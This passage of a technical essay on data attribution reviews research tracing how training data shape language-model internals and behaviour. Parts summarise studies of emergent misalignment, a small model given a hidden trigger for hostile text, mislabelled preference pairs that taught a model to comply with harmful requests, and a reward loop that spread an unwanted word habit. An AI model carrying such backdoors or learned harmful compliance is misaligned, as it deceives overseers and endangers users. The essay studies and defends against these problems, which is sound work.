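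The head's formation doesn't depend on particular samples either. When Chen and colleagues replaced the top-ranked samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top-ranked samples from earlier or later in training, the replacements worked about as well. Influential samples were spread evenly over the window, even though the induction score rose abruptly. The researchers conclude that evidence for copying accumulates steadily and the head forms once there is enough of it.

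Suppose each training step contributes one unit of evidence, and the head forms at 1,000 units. If the top 10% of samples provide half of the evidence, the same head still forms without them, but at step 2,000 instead of step 1,000. Deleting a random 10% instead delays the same head only to about step 1,111.

This simple model fails in one of their experiments. They discarded the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose noticeably. If evidence added up, the head would have needed 20,000 steps. One possible reason is that Adam, the optimiser used for Pythia, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients. The remaining samples, about 51 in each step, could move the weights about as far as the usual 1,024, though less accurately.

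The 95% experiment shows that the head can begin to develop with far less data, but it provides little evidence about whether the head needs repetitive text, because a random 5% of the samples contains the same proportion of XML and LaTeX as the full set. The deletion runs removed repetitive text more selectively, but they left 90% of the window in place, including many samples with a weaker positive influence. Testing whether repetitive text is necessary would require removing as much of it as possible throughout training. Even then, the head might well form, because ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases.

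A claim about influence on a developing structure therefore has to include the training step at which φ is measured. If the induction score is 0.4 at step 1,500 in the normal run and 0.2 in the deletion run, and both reach 0.45 by step 3,000, then the effect of the deleted texts is 0.2 at step 1,500 and zero at step 3,000. Both values are correct, but explaining why the finished model has an induction head requires the later one, while making training faster requires the earlier one.

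Models with equal final scores can still differ in structure. In the smallest model, changing the data moved the scores of most induction heads in the same direction. In the largest, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A deletion could therefore greatly affect one head but hardly affect the network's ability to copy, so the deleted texts may matter when φ is the score of head 10 in layer 5 but not when φ is the highest score among all heads.

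### Effects through other parts of the network

Because the method uses only the target head's weights, it leaves out effects through other heads. As a simple example, suppose the strength of copying is p × q, where p is how reliably a previous-token head marks each token with its predecessor and q is how well the induction head uses those marks. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, a text that raises p by 0.1 increases copying by 0.06, while a text that raises q by 0.1 increases it by 0.02. A ranking based on the induction head's weights would still put the second text first, because the first text acts entirely through the previous-token head.

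Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They did not sum influence along the whole path because the total would mix a text's effect on the previous-token head with its effect on the induction head. This makes the ranking easier to interpret, but it may miss very important texts.

Discarding a sample's gradient during retraining stops that sample from changing any weight in the model, including those outside the head. The retraining therefore shows that the top-ranked texts, as a group, affect the head, but not that they do so through the head's own weights, as the ranking assumes. Samples selected for one induction head also had an estimated influence on the model's other induction heads about ten times as strong as on other kinds of heads. The ranking thus seems to identify texts that promote copying in general.

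Effects through other components also complicate the paper's claim that induction heads support in-context learning. The researchers measured how well a model uses earlier context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss over the first 50, where a larger drop means better use. Deleting the top-ranked samples reduced this drop and weakened the induction heads, while duplicating the samples improved both. Chen and colleagues describe this as direct causal evidence for their claim, although they concede that hidden confounders remain possible.

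The concession matters because the data could be a common cause, making both scores fall even if neither affected the other. Any component that uses earlier context helps predict repetitive text, so deleting that text might weaken the induction heads and, separately, other components that help with long texts. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it contains less repetitive text. A more direct test would switch off the induction heads in both the normal and the altered model. If the difference in context use disappeared, the heads would account for it. The smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture but not the data, so it avoids this problem, and the two kinds of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

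### Larger models and autoencoder features

Chen and colleagues also ranked texts for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 hours, respectively, on a single graphics processor. The top-ranked samples included alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and lists of television episodes. The researchers suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. But they did not retrain these models, so we don't know whether removing such texts would have changed the heads.

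The evidence for sparse autoencoder features is weaker still. The top-ranked samples for a Pythia-70M feature that is active on LaTeX contained LaTeX, and those for a feature associated with line breaks contained many line breaks. Searching for texts that strongly activate each feature would probably have given similar lists.

Another problem is that, for an autoencoder feature, the paper's list of design choices specifies examining the feature's encoder and decoder weights. Researchers train the autoencoder separately, on the finished model's activations, so the original training texts never updated those weights. Finding out how the model came to represent LaTeX would require tracing the texts' effect on the language model's own weights while keeping the feature's direction fixed.

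### Tracing a concept direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do keep a direction fixed. They choose a vector v in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept and use

φ(W) = v · a(x, W),

where a(x, W) is the activation on a test input x. The influence formula then estimates how each training example affects the activation along v. The gradients cover all the attention layers in most of their experiments, so the estimate includes effects from many parts of the model.

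Their main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For v, they used persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits such as evil or sycophancy. The test inputs were the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly.

They also derived two faster methods by simplifying the formula. If one ignores the curvature and the way in which one text's update affects another text's activations, what remains is the match between v and the direction in which a training example pushes the activations. Projection difference approximates this by

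v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)],

and the vector filter drops the second term. Suppose v = (1, 0). For one example, the training answer has activation (3, 1) and the model's own answer (2.5, 0). For another, the activations are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The vector filter gives 3 and 1, so it ranks the first example higher. Projection difference gives 0.5 and 2, so it ranks the second higher. The first training answer expresses the concept strongly, but the model would have given a similar answer anyway and has less to learn from it.

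For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. The two faster methods don't use the fine-tuned model, so researchers can apply them before fine-tuning.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed either the highest-ranked examples or the same number of lowest-ranked ones, so that both training sets were the same size. They then retrained the models and had a language model judge how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

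For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems, where the bad data look least like evil answers. For sycophancy, projection difference worked best on two of the datasets. Retraining confirmed that the rankings are useful, though the best method varied.

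In one case, training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and training on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high. Half of the full dataset is harmless, so a random selection of only insecure examples might also have produced a higher score. The result therefore doesn't show that the highest-ranked examples are worse than other insecure code.

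The retraining also leaves open whether v is the right target. The researchers ranked examples by their effect on the activation along v but then measured the model's answers. Suppose insecure code increases the activation along v and separately makes the answers more evil. Ranking by v would find the insecure code, and removing it would improve the answers, even if v played no part in the change. Confirming an effect on the representation would require measuring v · a(x, W) in the retrained models. To test whether the representation matters for the answers, researchers could hold that activation constant during the test and see whether the evil answers return to normal.

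In a small additional experiment, the researchers looked for the target without knowing the behaviour in advance. They gave a model with 33 million parameters a hidden behaviour of producing hostile text when a trigger phrase appears. They then trained crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that cover several layers, before and after this change, and selected features whose directions had changed in an unusual way. Ranking the training data by influence on these features separated examples containing the trigger from ordinary ones, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946. This is a good way to find suspicious data, but it is weaker evidence about the source of the features, because the researchers relied on known labels to check the ranking and did not retrain the model without the examples.

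Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on less artificial data, conversations written by volunteers. This raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked as safest, the instruction-following score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8. Training on less data may itself keep a model closer to its starting point, so the filter's ranking might not explain all of the difference in evil scores.

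### Tracing a formula for refusal

Some behaviours may depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. They selected 75 sparse autoencoder features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the log probability of a reply beginning "I can't" from those activations. They call this formula a symbolic policy and attribute its coefficients to training examples.

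If X contains the activations on a set of prompts and Y the log probabilities of refusal, the coefficients are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where λ discourages large values. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers took one training step on that example and measured the changes in X and Y. This separates two ways in which the example can change the formula. The model may represent the prompts differently, or it may become more or less likely to refuse prompts that it represents as before.

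Their results suggest that training examples often have side effects. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would expect. It had a similar effect on the link between refusal and a feature for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups.

But the formula describes the model's decisions poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On harmful prompts alone, the figures were 67.3% and 62.6%. Its advantage over guessing was larger when there were equal numbers of refused and accepted harmful prompts, at 63.9% against 50%. Habibi and colleagues therefore describe it as a rough substitute for the model's behaviour.

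The coefficients are also hard to interpret, partly because the formula has no constant term. Suppose two prompts activate a feature at 1 and 2, the log probability of refusal is −28 for both, and λ = 5. The feature says nothing about refusal, yet its coefficient is

(1 × −28 + 2 × −28) / (1² + 2² + 5) = −8.4.

The coefficient is negative because the formula can't otherwise produce values near −28. In the actual study, the thresholds for predicting a refusal were between about −26 and −28, and nearly all of the largest coefficients were negative. The researchers attribute some of these negative coefficients to gaps in the model's safety training. Independent evidence supports this explanation for the feature concerning religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused 32.0% of the prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall. However, the feature with the largest positive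 coefficient was also associated with fewer refusals.

The missing constant also affects the attribution. If a training example raises both log probabilities in the example above to −27, the coefficient changes from −8.4 to −8.1. The feature then seems more closely linked to refusal, although the training example affected both prompts equally. This may help explain why 71 of the 75 coefficients moved in a consistent direction across all 200 training examples.

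The target is defined by its correlation with refusal. A coefficient describes how a feature and refusal vary together across prompts, and it can change even if the model doesn't use the feature. The researchers showed that changing a single refusal direction in the same layer affects refusals, but this doesn't show that each of the 75 features affects them.

To test the method, the researchers removed training examples that mainly affected unintended features and fine-tuned the model again. In one version a numerical rule selected the examples, and in another a person reviewed them. A language model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

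| Model | Correct decisions | Refusals that were justified | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74.0% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97.0% |
| Without examples selected by rule | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| Without examples selected by a person | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96.0% |

Human review improved the result by 4.5 percentage points, or nine prompts out of 200, and the rule improved it by a single prompt. Habibi and colleagues used one seed and did not test removing the same number of random examples as a control. They also note that the selection and evaluation prompts overlapped. The results are therefore only weak evidence for the ranking, especially as the version that worked better relied on human judgement.

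### Probes and preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) investigated a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B, a widely available model. The model refuses many harmful requests but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The fault appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one.

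For each of the 378,341 pairs, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the rejected answer from the average activation on the accepted one, using the model from before this stage. They calculated a similar difference between complying and refusing for 150 prompts that triggered the fault, and averaged the results. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of each pair's difference matched that of this average, with the closest first. Many harmful examples were mislabelled pairs, in which the accepted answer complied with a dangerous request and the rejected one refused. These pairs came from an automatic process in which another model graded the answers.

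The researchers removed 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated this stage of training in full. The rate of harmful answers fell by about 63%, to 2.9%. When they swapped the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs, the rate fell by 78%, to 1.7%. Both results were better than those from a gradient-based method and from a language model that read the data. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two methods.

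Removal is the better test of where the fault came from, because swapping also adds 30,000 examples that favour refusal, which could reduce harmful answers by themselves.

As with persona vectors, the retraining measured behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri chose the layer by testing how well adding the direction to the activations steers the model, which gives some evidence that the direction can affect the answers. But this doesn't show that the removed pairs produced the fault by changing that direction, because the same pairs could have taught the model to comply in several ways at once.

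Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used activation differences to predict the effects of this kind of training without running it. Across the values they measured in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, which is a strong result for forecasting. But many of the values involve refusing requests, so a general shift towards or away from refusal could change them together. The correlation alone therefore can't show which data changed each value.

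### When removing the top-ranked examples doesn't help

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested similar methods on more ordinary behaviour. They used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, and studied seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they ranked the examples with probes, other activation-based methods, EK-FAC and a language model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

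Except for refusal, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for this habit did not make the model use such phrases less often. One probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but that training run had gone badly in general, and the model scored like an untrained assistant on every other habit as well. Checking unrelated behaviour can prevent this mistake.

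The methods did have some use. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

| Method of removal | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
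| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.0% |

Filtering by activation similarity removed fewer financial examples than filtering with EK-FAC, but the resulting model gave half as many misaligned answers. The financial examples therefore probably differ in how much harm they do, and a method that finds more examples from the right category doesn't necessarily find more of the ones that cause misalignment.

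Rosser and Lee suggest that most of the other habits already existed in the model as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers brings the persona out. As evidence, when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems, the habits still appeared, though some were weaker. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. They also consider the possibility that the effect is real but spread thinly across all the data. Either explanation would make the top 10% easy to replace.

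The experiments used a small sample of the data and a shortened form of training, so full fine-tuning could give different results. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for the habit of validating feelings, when the experiments started from an earlier version of the model, trained on a smaller amount of assistant-like text. This fits the idea that such habits come partly from earlier training, which none of the rankings covered.

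Refusal, by contrast, did not increase when the model trained only on coding problems. Removing the examples ranked highest for refusal reduced it, and the model began to refuse again when the researchers added the top-ranked 25% to the coding problems. The refusal rankings therefore correctly predicted the effects of both removing and adding examples.

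## Can random variation in the weights reveal the effect of data?

Small random changes to a trained model's weights change both its loss on a given page and the score of its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The covariance of the two, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, measures how much they vary together. If the random changes follow one particular distribution, the covariance gives the effect that training more on that page would have on the score. This is true even though covariance is symmetric, like mutual information, and the loss and the score both depend on the weights but don't affect each other.

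### The covariance identity

Give every setting w of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−E(w)), where the energy E is the total training loss. Each increase of 1 in the energy makes a setting about 2.7 times less probable. For losses that are negative log probabilities, as in language models, this is a Bayesian posterior, the beliefs about the weights that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data. (A term for prior beliefs can be part of E.)

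Training more on a page with loss V(w) changes the energy to E(w) + hV(w), where h is the amount of extra weight. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of a probe function φ before the change. For small h, exp(−hV) is about 1 − hV, so the new average is

(⟨φ⟩ − h⟨φV⟩) / (1 − h⟨V⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − h(⟨φV⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨V⟩).

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and V, so

change in ⟨φ⟩ ≈ −h × Cov(φ, V).

A single weight with energy 2w² has probability proportional to exp(−2w²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25. If new data add −0.2w to the energy, larger values of w become more likely. The covariance of w and −0.2w is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, so the formula predicts that the mean rises by 0.05. Completing the square confirms this, because 2w² − 0.2w equals 2(w − 0.05)² minus a constant.

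The cause in this calculation is h, which stays at zero while φ and V vary together. We know the direction of causation because data enter the energy and the energy determines the distribution of weights. Swapping φ and V gives the same number for a different intervention, which is to add the bridge score to the training loss as a penalty and measure the loss on the page.

The identity therefore holds only if w comes from the right distribution. If an analyst instead drew w from a Gaussian with variance 1, the same calculation would give a shift of 0.2, four times the correct value.

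### Bayesian influence functions

The identity is related to classical influence functions, which divide by the curvature of the loss. In the example, the loss 2w² has curvature 4, and the inverse of 4 is 0.25, the variance of w. Random variation thus contains the information that the classical method gets by inverting the Hessian.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define the influence of a training example on φ as −Cov(ℓ, φ), where ℓ is the loss on the example. Nobody can sample from the whole distribution for a large network, so the method keeps the samples near the trained weights w* by adding (γ/2)|w − w*|² to the energy. To a first approximation, the result is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping.

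Sampling starts from the trained weights and uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of data, pulls them back towards their starting point and adds Gaussian noise. Researchers record φ and the losses during sampling. Suppose four sampled models have bridge scores of 0.60, 0.62, 0.62 and 0.64, and losses on a page of 3.2, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.8. The covariance between score and loss is −0.002, so one extra copy of the page would raise the expected score by about 0.002.

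Four draws are far too few in practice. If the true correlation between score and loss is 0.01, it takes about 40,000 independent draws for the estimate to reach twice its standard error, and successive draws are not independent. Kreer and colleagues used about 2,000 draws in their speed comparison, which would be too few to distinguish weak influences of single pages from noise.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining an image network on random subsets of CIFAR-10. It predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, the method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. For the largest Pythia models, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 sequences against 18 queries, but they did not retrain those models to check its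 accuracy.

A single set of draws is enough to give the influence of every token on every other token. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" varied together, as did those on "3" and "three".

### Influence at different stages of training

The sampling can start from any checkpoint, so it can also show how influence changes during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive what should happen when a model switches from one solution, U, to another, V. During the switch, the distribution divides its probability between the two. The covariance of the losses a and b on two texts is then the average covariance within each solution plus

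π(1 − π)(a_U − a_V)(b_U − b_V),

where π is the probability of U, and a_U is the average loss on the first text under U. Suppose the switch lowers the first loss from 3 to 1 and the second from 2 to 1. The extra term is 0.5 when π is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when π is 0.99. Influence should therefore peak during the switch, especially between texts on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign.

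Lee and colleagues found both effects in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight plants and animals. More training on the dog helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but did harm when it later learned to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. This agreement is less impressive because they had chosen the sampler settings that best matched such retraining. But in a further experiment they removed examples only during short windows, and the removal had the largest effect when the estimated influence peaked.

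In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that complete repeated patterns began to change around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier research on these models had found a similar rise and decline in the induction circuit. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model with extra weight on repeated patterns. Adding the weight as the circuit began to form sped up the formation of induction heads much more than adding it earlier. This is direct evidence that the same data can affect an internal structure more at one point in training than at another.

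### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the identity to parts of a network. They mix a small share h of some other text, such as code, into the data distribution. The susceptibility of φ to this shift is the rate at which its average changes with h, divided by a known factor, nβ, which sets how strongly the loss counts in the energy. By the identity,

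susceptibility = −Cov(φ, loss on the other text − loss on the original data).

The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

For an attention head, φ is the increase in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values, so it is zero at the trained weights. Its average over the random changes measures how much the head's weights can vary without harming predictions. It does not directly measure what the head attends to or copies.

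This average is closely related to the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A single weight with energy 2w² has an average energy of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, while a weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimated this complexity for each head of a small transformer. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on the general training data, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have shaped that head. However, they compared these values by changing the text used to evaluate a finished model. This shows which text the head matters for, but the head could have learned its rule from other text.

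Susceptibilities come closer to the question about training data, because the shift applies to the distribution that determines the weights. Baker and colleagues studied the same type of transformer, with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and calculated every head's susceptibility to extra weight on each token in its context. They then subtracted each head's average. A negative result means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive result suggests that the head suppresses the token.

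They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. The first component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly separated word endings from word starts and spaces. The second component explained only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated induction patterns from word endings. It was also positive for the five heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven. The circuit's heads stood out in the same way in all four models trained with different seeds.

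This links a kind of text to a set of heads without anyone specifying the heads in advance. But the link describes how the trained heads would respond to slightly more of that text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracked the same susceptibilities through training. Induction patterns separated from other tokens as the induction circuit formed, and spaces and line breaks formed a previously unnoticed group. The timing is consistent with these patterns in the data having shaped the heads, but cannot prove that they did.

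*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using a larger model, Pythia-14M. An automatic method found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities across the heads. One contained the exponent 2, another the opening brackets of functions, and another words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half of the clusters matched sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

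Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by treating each token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to statistical patterns in text. On this account, tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar susceptibilities. Identifying the patterns exactly would require the true distribution of text, which nobody has, so the link from a particular cluster to a particular pattern remains a hypothesis. The match with autoencoder features is evidence that the two methods find similar structure in finished models, but it doesn't test which data produced that structure.

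### Choosing data to produce an internal change

If susceptibilities predict how internal properties respond to data, one can solve the equations in the other direction. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists small changes in the data, dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages of the chosen internal properties, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Suppose one more unit of code raises the measured property of head 1 by 2 and that of head 2 by 1, while one more unit of legal text raises each by 1. Adding a unit of code and removing a unit of legal text then raises head 1 by 1 and leaves head 2 unchanged.

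When there are more kinds of text than heads, many changes in the data would have the desired effect. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest by using the pseudoinverse of χ. If the data affect a property only weakly, the method produces a large change and magnifies any error in the estimated susceptibilities.

Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They used the second principal component to select the tokens most closely linked to the circuit. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss, with four models for each weight. At weight 0, induction heads hardly formed. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with the usual weight typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with weight 4 often had three.

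Chen, Luo and Pan deleted at most 10% of the samples in one period, which left open whether induction heads need repetitive text. Wang and Murfet removed the training signal from the relevant tokens throughout training, which almost prevented the heads from forming. The repeated text still appeared in the model's input, so the heads seem to have needed the training signal for predicting repetitions. None of the four conditions tested a simpler rule, such as setting the weight of every repeated token pair to zero. Such a rule might work as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of the data than about the need for susceptibilities.

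The second experiment used transformers that judge whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested, such as ")(". A model can therefore fit the data perfectly by either checking the nesting or comparing the two counts. Its answers on the excluded sequences show which rule it learned, since only a model that checks nesting will reject them.

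In theory, the posterior favours the less complex of two solutions with equal loss, by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference in complexity, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one solution's complexity more than the other's. They found two recognisable types and generated more of each. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" sequences have slightly unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Both types break both rules, so adding them doesn't directly favour either one.

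| Training data | Intended result | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences, 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | More models compare counts | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | More models check nesting | 0.497 |

Retraining 100 models per dataset leaves little doubt that the data changed which rule the models learned. The theory only partly explains why. As predicted, the "almost nested" sequences raised the complexity of the nesting solution. The "almost equal" sequences should have raised the complexity of the counting solution, but they lowered the complexity of both solutions, with a larger drop for the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction.

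### The idealised learner and the real one

All these methods assume that training behaves like a draw from the distribution with probabilities proportional to exp(−E). Wang and Murfet describe the match between that distribution and the results of gradient descent as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Lee and colleagues call the difference between the two the main theoretical gap in their framework.

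Data order shows the gap most clearly. The energy is a sum over training examples, so it doesn't depend on their order, and the distribution is the same whether a laboratory trains on code first or last. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so the order can affect the result. Sampling at successive checkpoints shows how the model's sensitivity changes along that path, but the energy still doesn't depend on the order.

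Sampling only near the trained weights can also miss a page's effect on whether a feature forms. Suppose a corpus leads to the bridge feature under 60% of seeds, and removing a page would reduce this to 40%. Sampling around one model that has the feature explores slightly different versions of the feature and may never reach a model without it. The covariance can then be close to zero despite the page's effect. In the induction experiment, the prediction made from the finished circuit also held for its formation, but Wang and Murfet could only learn this by retraining.

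Like damping in classical influence functions, the pull towards the trained weights also changes the estimates. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to choose γ and the other settings in a principled way. For complexity estimates in transformers, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* adds that the true values are unknown and that the method assumes a checkpoint is at a minimum, which is often not the case.

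Even with the right distribution, the identity is accurate only for small changes in the data, a limit it also shares with classical influence functions. Changing a token's weight from 1 to 0 or 4 is a large change, so the induction experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but not the formula's estimate of its size.

All the retrained models described here were trained with ordinary optimisers, so the successful predictions are evidence for the assumption. However, they come from small systems, and most concern rankings or directions rather than sizes. A stricter test would change the data slightly, train many models with different seeds and data orders, and compare the size of the average change in an internal property with the size the covariance predicts.

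## What if the model helps produce its own training data?

The methods described so far assume that changing one training example leaves the others unchanged. This is true of a corpus completed before training began, but not of reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model generates the next answers, so an example that changes the model also changes the later data.

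OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that "Nerdy", a style that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for this style tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The words also became more common in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. Many examples containing them then turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the increase to a loop in which the reward makes the model use the words more often, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers makes them more common still.

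OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data, but it doesn't report retraining a model with only one of these changes. So we can't tell how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came from reused answers.

### Time order for each occurrence

For a fixed corpus, timing shows that the data influenced the model and not the reverse. Here both happened, and the mutual information between all the training text and the final habit would mix the two. Timing helps again if we apply it to each occurrence, meaning one use of one example at one step of training. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be successive versions of the model, and let D₁ and D₂ be the data that the first two generate:

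W₁ → D₁ → W₂ → D₂ → W₃.

Each version of the model also affects the next one directly. W₂ affects D₂, which then affects W₃, but D₂ cannot have affected W₂. A sentence that occurs in both D₁ and D₂ can have different causes and effects each time, so its influence is undefined until we specify which occurrence we mean.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loop by studying one round of training at a time. In each round of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model collects a batch of records and then makes several updates on that batch. The data stay fixed within the round, so gradient tracing works as usual. But the result leaves out any data the updated model collects afterwards.

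### Replay and intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines two effects that are the same for a fixed corpus but can differ when the model helps produce its training data. Both keep the history up to and including one occurrence of a training example, and change the weight of that occurrence's update from 1 to 1 + ε. With ε = −1, the learner skips the update, but the example stays in the records.

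The replay effect is the change in the outcome when the altered learner trains on the same later data as the original. The interventional effect is the average change when the altered learner collects its own later data. MAGIC estimates replay effects, as do the other methods that follow gradients through a recorded training run.

The outcome can be any number computed from the final learner, such as its average reward. To apply Rege's results to a representation, we have to use that representation's score, φ(W), as the outcome.

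Suppose an early update on a page about the Golden Gate Bridge raises the chance of the model's next story being about the bridge from 0.4 to 0.6. The model then trains on that story. The bridge feature ends at 0.70 after a bridge story and 0.30 after any other. Without the early update, it would end at 0.66 and 0.26 after the same stories.

Replay keeps the story fixed, so removing the update lowers the score by 0.04. Intervention lets the story change too, and the average score falls by 0.12, from 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.54 to 0.4 × 0.66 + 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.42. The extra 0.08 comes from the change in the stories.

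In general, let P(c) be the probability of later data c, and let W(c) be the final weights after training on them. Both depend on ε. The average outcome is Σ P(c) φ(W(c)), and the product rule gives its rate of change:

interventional effect = Σ P(c) × (rate of change of φ(W(c))) + Σ φ(W(c)) × (rate of change of P(c)).

The first sum is the expected replay effect, and the second corrects for the changed data. The correction is zero if the update doesn't affect which data the learner collects, or if all possible later data lead to the same φ. It can therefore differ between representations in the same training run. For example, if an update leads to more goblins in later answers, the correction may be large for a goblin feature but zero for the bridge feature.

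### An example with opposite signs

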